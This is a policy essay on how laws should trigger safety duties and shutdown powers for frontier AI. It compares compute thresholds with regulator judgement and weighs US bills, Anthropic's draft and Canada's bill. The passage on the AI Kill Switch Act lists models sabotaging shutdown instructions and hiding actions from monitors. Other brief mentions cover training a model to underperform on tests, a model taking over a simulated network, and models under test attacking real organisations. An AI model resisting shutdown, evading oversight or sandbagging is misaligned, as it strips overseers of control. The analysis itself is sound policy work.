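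A numerical threshold is easier to enforce than a judgement-based test, just as "Speed Limit 55" is easier to police than "drive safely", an example the Institute for Law & AI takes from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. By the early 1980s, between 500 and 1,000 American airline pilots were reaching 60 each year. Many would have fought for a hearing if the test had been "unreasonable risk" instead of age, since their careers were at stake. This advantage shrinks when there are fewer cases. The Comptroller received only about 120 formal applications a year in the 1970s and decided them in one central office, which is partly why Diver defended vague criteria there. There are even fewer frontier models, although each takes far longer to assess.

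### Adding up the costs

Kaplow's comparison puts several of these arguments on one scale. In simplified form:

> total cost = cost of making the trigger + (number of cases × cost of deciding each) + cost of errors

A rule usually costs more to make than a standard, because lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance, but less to apply, because nobody has to work it out again in each case. A rule therefore saves more money as the number of cases grows. The cost of deciding a case includes what developers spend on lawyers and tests, as well as what the regulator spends.

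All the figures in this hypothetical example are invented. Over five years, developers produce 20 models that might need an independent safety test, and two of them are dangerous. A needless test costs $20 million in fees and delay. If a dangerous model goes untested, there is a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster that the test would have prevented, so each miss has an expected cost of $1 billion. On average, the threshold misses 0.5 of the two dangerous models, and an active regulator misses 0.2.

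| | Fixed threshold | Regulator's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Making the trigger | $10m | $2m |
| Deciding 20 cases | 20 × $0.1m = $2m | 20 × $5m = $100m |
| Needless tests | 8 × $20m = $160m | 4 × $20m = $80m |
| Missed dangerous models | 0.5 × $1,000m = $500m | 0.2 × $1,000m = $200m |
| **Total** | **$672m** | **$382m** |

The judgement trigger is $290 million cheaper. Each decision costs 50 times as much, but with only 20 models, decision costs hardly matter. If there were 60 more models, all harmless and correctly classified under both triggers, the threshold would be slightly cheaper.

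On these numbers, the judgement trigger is cheaper whenever a miss has an expected cost above about $33 million, whatever the exact size of the disaster. This result depends on the regulator being better than the threshold at spotting dangerous models. If the regulator misses just as many, the threshold is cheaper by $10 million.

An even more fragile assumption is that the regulator acts at all. If it never reaches a view, because it has lost its staff or fears a political fight, both dangerous models go untested and the total rises to about $2 billion. Suppose there is a probability *p* of this happening. The two triggers then cost the same when

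> (1 − *p*) × 382 + *p* × 2,002 = 672

which gives a *p* of about 18%. With any higher chance of complete inaction, the threshold is the better choice. People often cite the prospect of catastrophe as a reason to trust a regulator's judgement over a number. It is a reason to prefer whichever trigger misses fewer dangerous models, and an inactive regulator misses all of them.

### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

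American financial regulation has used both kinds of trigger for large companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, covering capital, easily sold assets, *stress tests* (which estimate how a bank would cope with a bad economy) and plans for an orderly failure. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve explains that it kept discretion to apply the standards to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. It used that discretion largely to write a general rule in 2019, which set more thresholds by sorting banks into four categories based on their assets, foreign business, short-term funding and similar measures.

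Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. Most of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and it had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

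Under the earlier rules, the company would have needed enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve estimates that the company would have been about $14 billion short in February 2023. This is evidence that weakening the fixed rules did harm, but not proof that the old ones would have saved the bank, since another $14 billion would not have covered the withdrawals of 9 March alone. The Federal Reserve also concedes that the company might have managed its size and foreign business to stay outside the stricter rules. But closer monitoring might have led the company to take fewer risks.

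The thresholds that did apply took effect too slowly. Growing banks had long transition periods, so one that had tripled in size in two years was not due for its first official stress test until 2024.

The supervisors' judgement failed more plainly. They had 31 open findings against the company, about three times the number at similar firms, yet they rated its liquidity satisfactory in August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve criticises their approach as "too deliberative" and says they kept accumulating evidence while the company deteriorated. They had legal powers, access to the bank's records and a team of about 20 people, and they knew about many of the problems, but they still acted too late.

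They also worked under political signals that are not apparent from the statute's wording. Congress had formally left the middle tier of banks to the Federal Reserve's discretion. But Vallardes (2023), in written testimony to the Senate, quotes Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, as saying in 2018 that the new act "directs us to further tailor" regulation of banks above $100 billion. Supervisors were later reluctant to be seen applying large-bank standards early. An AI regulator whose government wants to win a technological race could interpret its own discretion similarly.

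American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* agrees with the Federal Reserve that managers and supervisors failed, but blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions instead of the 2018 reform. Higher rates explain why the securities lost value, but most banks survived the same rates. The Federal Reserve (2023) warned that its staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with hindsight.

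### MetLife's successful challenge

Congress chose a judgement trigger for large financial companies that are not banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, could place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if it determined that the company's financial distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The council designated the insurer MetLife for this supervision in December 2014.

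In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation for three reasons. The council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It predicted damage to other companies without properly estimating their losses. It also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

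The ruling supports the premise that courts can correct a regulator's judgement. Collyer examined the council's reasoning without deciding for herself whether MetLife was dangerous. If Congress had covered insurers with an asset threshold, as it did with banks, there would have been no reasoning to examine and MetLife would have had to comply.

It is less clear that the council had made the substantive mistake Collyer described. A law meant to prepare for rare disasters can sensibly have regulators consider what would happen if a company failed, even when failure is unlikely. The words "could pose a threat" can arguably be read that way. No appeal court settled the point, because the government and MetLife agreed to drop the appeal in January 2018, after a change of administration. By October that year, none of the four companies the council had designated was still designated.

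MetLife got the council's decision corrected about 15 months after it was made. Nobody got the supervisors' delay at Silicon Valley Bank corrected in a similar way, and it is hard to see who could have. A depositor would have needed to know about confidential findings and then persuade a judge to order an enforcement action.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Assets are a better measure for bank regulation than training compute is for AI regulation. Accountants count a bank's assets every quarter, and larger banks have historically done more damage when they failed. The history of the $50 billion threshold is therefore weak evidence about whether 10²⁶ operations, or any number of operations, is a sensible threshold for AI.

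A developer can also release a far more capable model in a single day, whereas even Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth took two years. After the bank failed, the government protected its depositors within a weekend. It could not do anything comparable about a dangerous model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded. Delay is therefore likely to do more harm with AI. An AI regulator starts with fewer staff and weaker powers of access than a bank regulator, and with no tradition of routine examination.

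*MetLife* is also an imperfect precedent. Collyer could reasonably expect loss estimates because insurers publish detailed accounts and some have failed before. A regulator judging a new kind of AI capability can estimate a range of losses, but far less reliably. If a court demanded the same precision, Clause B would be nearly unusable for the risks that prompted it.

### What strong deference protects

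Courts could make Clause B easier to use by deferring strongly to the regulator. The main justification is the regulator's expertise, since a judge who has studied virology for a week should hesitate to overrule career virologists. Deference could also help the regulator act sooner. If it expects a hostile review of every prediction, it may spend another six months gathering evidence. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors delayed that long even without pressure from a court.

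The pilots' dispute shows what a developer might face if it challenged a regulator's judgement. When the pilots' union challenged the age limit, the judges refused to substitute "their untutored judgment for the expert knowledge" of the officials. Individual pilots then asked the FAA for exemptions. Diver reports that the agency refused every request without a hearing, and appeal courts upheld it each time. Congress did not raise the limit to 65 until 2007, nearly half a century after the FAA set it. The FAA may have been right for much of that period, but courts this deferential would have upheld the limit even if it had been wrong, because nobody outside the agency was checking whether it was justified.

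Deference can protect favouritism in the same way. In 1980 the staff of a Senate committee reported that vague chartering standards had exposed the Comptroller to charges of favouritism, and pointed to inconsistent decisions and disagreements among his own reviewers. Comptrollers had given few reasons for their decisions, so the charge was difficult to prove or refute. Diver still thought the vague criteria suited the work. Rejected applicants could at least try again or seek a state charter. A developer that a national AI regulator treats unfairly may have nowhere else to apply, so it has a stronger claim to close review by a court.

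Judicial deference protects a regulator most when it fails to act. A regulator that says it is "not yet satisfied" has made no finding to challenge, and a deferential court will seldom ask why. In the hypothetical, an inactive regulator does more harm than all the false alarms and the burden of making decisions combined. An enforceable deadline would let a judge demand a decision without claiming expertise in AI.

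## How different triggers would treat the same frontier models

Two hypothetical models are nearly ready for release. Model X was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations by a small company that earned $30 million last year. A university group tested an early version and found that it took over a simulated company network in nine runs out of ten, which few models of any size can do. Model Y was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many, by a large company that earned $6 billion last year and has spent $12 billion on AI over three years. Its scores on tests of hacking, biology and autonomy are similar to those of models that have been on sale for a year without serious trouble.

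A threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers Y and misses X. LawAI called an error in both directions "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible" in its comments on a draft of the California report on frontier AI.

### The same duty under five clauses

Suppose that a developer must commission an independent safety test before release if one of these conditions holds:

- Compute and revenue: the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.
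- Satisfaction: the regulator is satisfied that the model poses a serious risk to public safety, as in Clause B.
- Reasonable grounds: the regulator has reasonable grounds to believe, under criteria it has published, that the model poses such a risk.
- Presumption and designation: the model used more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer has not proved it safe, or the regulator has designated it, as in Clause C.
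- Court order: a judge finds, on the regulator's application, that the model poses such a risk and orders the test.

| Clause | X | Y | When the developer knows | Who must prove what | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue | No duty | Duty | Before training | To impose a fine, the regulator must prove both figures | Were both figures above the line? |
| Satisfaction | Duty if the regulator acts | Probably no duty | When the regulator decides | The developer must prove a legal defect in the decision | Did the regulator reach its view lawfully? |
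| Reasonable grounds | Duty if the regulator acts | No duty | Roughly, after running the published tests | The regulator needs supporting facts; the developer must usually show that they fall short | Would the facts lead a reasonable person to that belief? |
| Presumption and designation | Duty if designated | Duty unless rebutted | Y's before training; X's on designation | Y's developer must prove safety; the regulator must justify designating X | Did the regulator assess the proof, or make the designation, lawfully? |
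| Court order | Duty if the judge is persuaded | No duty | When the judge rules | The regulator must prove the risk | On appeal, did the judge make an error? |

Y's inclusion under the first clause is defensible, because nobody knew before training that Y would turn out to be ordinary, and its reassuring scores exist only because somebody tested it. The failure to cover X is harder to defend. X is also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Lowering the first clause's threshold enough to cover X would also bring in Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly five times X's compute and has been available to download since 2024.

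Under the satisfaction clause, the regulator could easily defend a decision about X, because it would have a test result directly relevant to public safety. A decision that Y poses a serious risk merely because it is large would be vulnerable, for the reason the agency lost in *Benzene*. Still, Y's developer would never get a firm answer, because the regulator could become satisfied that Y poses a serious risk at any time before release and would have no duty to announce that it was not satisfied.

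Published criteria would solve much of that problem. If one criterion were that a model takes over a specified test network in at least half of all runs, X's developer could run the test itself and learn the likely result weeks before the regulator acted. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Mugesera v. Canada* (2005) that "reasonable grounds to believe" requires more than suspicion but less than proof that something is more likely than not. X's test results should meet that standard even if experts dispute their practical significance.

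The criteria are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the evaluations of severe risk in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depend on methods that do not yet exist. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a published test. If the criteria are a complete list, the regulator can't act on a danger that nobody foresaw. If they are only examples, developers lose some predictability, and a regulator that departs from them should explain why, which the council that designated MetLife failed to do.

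The presumption covers Y and lets the regulator cover X too. Y's developer would gain little from its right of rebuttal, because proving that Y is safe would take much the same evidence as the independent test, so it might as well commission the test. Rebuttal is more useful where the presumption brings lasting duties, as it does in the EU.

A court order gives developers the most protection. X's developer could tell the judge that the simulated network had no human defenders and that the released version will block hacking requests. The judge would have to decide whether a serious risk remained, not just whether the regulator's view was reasonable. In an emergency, though, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, even before hearing the other side. An order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

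If the regulator does nothing, X goes untested under all five clauses. The university group knows what X can do, but no clause requires the group or X's developer to tell anyone.

### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model "upon finding" that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as California's: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

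This power could never reach X, because a frontier model must have used more than 10²⁶ operations. (The introduced text prints the figure as "10✖26", which is literally 260. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives 10²⁶, and a court would almost certainly correct the slip.) The bill requires an under secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and excludes the others, but it allows that official only to raise the number. If small models like X became common, the official would be required to cover them but could not lower the threshold to do so.

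Y is covered, though Commerce would need evidence before suspending the model. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the harm could be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must add something to the definition, and a court might agree. A drafter who wants the harm to be close should apply "imminent" to the harm.

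The bill also makes this power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give Y's developer some protection against improvised measures like those of 2026, but an official could still cite another ground, as the June export-control letter did with foreign military intelligence. X's developer would have no such protection, because X is not a frontier model.

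*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for providing so little for the office that would run the scheme. That matters more because the bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models, so states could not make up for a weak federal office.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, or something milder, after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". These incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Incidents in structured testing do not count, so X's results, however alarming, would not be enough.

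X would also fall outside the bill's initial coverage, which is limited to systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Suppose that a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour:

> X: 8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 5.6 million hours ≈ $11 million
>
> Y: 2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 139 million hours ≈ $278 million

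At these prices, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and it will buy more as computing gets cheaper. The bill requires the department to update its definitions every year, taking models' capabilities into account, so a later rule might cover X.

The trigger comes too late for a model whose first serious incident is a catastrophe. It is also broad, because a "loss-of-control scenario" can be any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and software agents routinely do that in trivial ways. Much of the protection against orders over trivial cases therefore comes from the requirement that an order be proportionate. The exclusion for structured testing also needs clarifying after the summer of 2026, when models under test attacked real organisations. A regulator could reasonably argue that a test stops being structured once the model is inside somebody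 else's network.

In late November the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted that no federal proposal to suspend or shut down dangerous systems had become law. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the President is a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

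### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed leaving the decision to a judge. It confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set out in California's law. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, and that no other federal agency could halt a model.

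Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order. The criticism is fair, but Congress could fix the omission by adding one sentence.

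The draft would probably not cover X. It builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Quartz (2026), the framework covers models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. X fails both tests. Y passes both, but Commerce would have no grounds to act against it.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud would not count toward the threshold. A high bar is defensible for a power to shut down a product that millions of people use, but less so when the same bill bars every other federal agency from halting the model. Nobody could use a milder law to suspend a model that might kill twenty people.

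Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a partial defence of the draft by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that emergency powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit them. Anthropic's experience in March and June supports this. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. These points can both be true. The draft also makes it harder to act against developers with far worse safety records than Anthropic's.

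A judge can rule only on the evidence that reaches the court, and much of it would come from outside evaluators. The draft would require these evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and developers would pay them. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than let them certify themselves.

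Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Dario Amodei went further on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would let states adopt stricter rules and would allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. A capability limit suits X much better than a compute threshold, provided that the law covers small developers. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, thinks slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

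### Canada's lapsed bill

The Canadian government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Section 17 would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact system", or stop making it available, if the minister had "reasonable grounds to believe" that its use gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". The harm had to be imminent, which is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's definition, but it could be much smaller, since injury or economic loss to one individual would count.

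The section had no compute threshold, so it could have applied to X if X was a high-impact system. That would have depended on regulations the government had not written when the bill died in January 2025. Critics, including the law professor Teresa Scassa, objected that the minister responsible for promoting the industry would also police it. This conflict of interest matters most when the minister can choose not to use a power.

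| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main condition | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Not covered | Covered, but evidence lacking |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that an incident has occurred | Not covered at first | Covered, but no incident |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Proof of imminent, very large harm | Probably not covered | Probably covered, but evidence lacking |
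| Canada's bill | A minister | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a serious risk of imminent harm | Would have depended on regulations | Would have depended on regulations |

All three American proposals begin with a test of size and would not apply to X, at least at first. They are mostly designed to stop a government from wrongly suspending a model like Y.

### Which safeguards are worth having

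The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, including the facts behind a suspension. Writing them takes the regulator perhaps a day and gives a court something to check. Hegseth's six identical letters show how easily an official can satisfy such a rule with stock phrases. A better rule would require the regulator to name the model version it judged, the tests it relied on, the harm it expects and the milder measures it rejected.

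*Prior notice* is the easiest way to catch a factual mistake, such as the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely. But it could also defeat the purpose of an order, because with a week's warning X's developer could publish the weights, and nobody could recall them. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary skip notice when a risk is too imminent, but requires a written explanation. A drafter could instead require notice but freeze any release for 72 hours while the developer replies.

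The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders can last up to 45 days, which is too long for the amount of review they receive. Ten days without court review would be easier to justify. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. Courts generally cannot review the order until the Secretary makes it final, except on claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. A claim that the Secretary used one order to punish a company's speech does not obviously fit that exception, so a provisional order as short as the June export restriction might never reach a judge.

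*Expiry dates* end an order unless the regulator acts to renew it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. That suits a field where test results go out of date within weeks. But the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so an order could last for years. An expiry date could also free X from an order simply because the tests were slow. A sensible compromise would let the regulator renew an order once on its own and require a judge's approval after that.

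*Expert advice* helps only if the expert can disagree with the regulator. The FRONTIER Act makes the Secretary consult the under secretary, but the Secretary appoints the under secretary and doesn't need their agreement. The EU's scientific panel is more independent. A drafter could require an outside panel to publish its advice within a few days and the regulator to explain any departure from it. Experts can judge whether X is likely to break into a hospital network, but not how much of that risk the public should accept.

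A *full appeal on the facts* would protect Y's developer against a decision that was reasonable but wrong, which judicial review generally does not. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can hear new evidence and replace many officials' decisions with its own. In the FRONTIER Act, the closest equivalent is the hearing on a provisional order, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary also appoints the hearing officer, and a court later reviews only whether the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge examines the facts before any order takes effect. The public bears the delay if the hearing comes before the order, and the developer bears it if the hearing comes afterwards. The order should come first, with a full appeal soon after, if the developer could make the model irretrievable by publishing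 its weights.

A *duty to decide when asked* is the only safeguard on this list that does much to address X. The American bills set deadlines mostly for the developer's benefit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the section on emergency orders sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. The AI Kill Switch Act treats a developer's request for reconsideration as refused if the department has not answered within five days, so the developer gets a quick answer without reasons.

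A better duty would require the regulator to give a reasoned answer to a credible alert within, say, 14 days. To keep the number manageable, a law could limit formal alerts to licensed evaluators, government testers and a company's own staff. The regulator could still refuse to act on X, but a court could review that decision.

### Light and heavy duties

Reporting and suspension should have different triggers because a needless report costs so much less than a needless suspension. A regulator that weighs only costs should impose a duty when

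> chance that the model is dangerous > cost of the duty ÷ harm the duty would prevent if it is

Suppose again that a dangerous model has an expected harm of $1 billion. A test or a suspension prevents all of that harm, but a report prevents only a fifth of it on average because the regulator may not act on the report. The costs are invented.

| Duty | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Chance of danger needed |
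|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $0.2m | $200m | 0.1% |
| Independent test | $20m | $1,000m | 2% |
| Six-month suspension of Y | $500m | $1,000m | 50% |

A compute threshold can show that a model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, but showing a 50% chance would take evidence about the particular model. Light duties can therefore rest on objective thresholds, while suspension should require a judgement based on such evidence.

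The same arithmetic supports short interim orders. A ten-day suspension of Y would cost about $28 million, so a chance of just under 3% would justify it if the regulator could use those ten days to find and remove the danger. Suspending X for six months might cost its developer only $15 million, so on these numbers a chance of 1.5% would justify it. That reasoning is hard on small companies, since losing $15 million might bankrupt X's developer. A law could reduce the hardship by funding the tests and compensating a developer whose model turns out to be safe.

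The FRONTIER Act already separates light duties from heavy ones. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, such as losing control of a model, require no harm. Suspension requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and the article criticizes this arrangement because the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Canada's bill had more steps. A minister could demand records on reasonable grounds to believe that a system "could result in harm". To stop the system, the minister needed the same degree of belief in something much graver, a serious risk of imminent harm.

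The lightest duty would have to apply far below 10²⁶ operations to cover X. A law might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations to run a standard hacking test and report the result if the score is high. At the prices given earlier, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so a $100,000 test would add about 7% to the cost. That is a significant burden for a small company, but the same test would add less than 1% for X.

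More tiers would also mean more disputes about which tier a model belongs in, and more reports than a small office could read. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that a reporting duty would help only if somebody at the regulator had to read the report and decide what to do about it.
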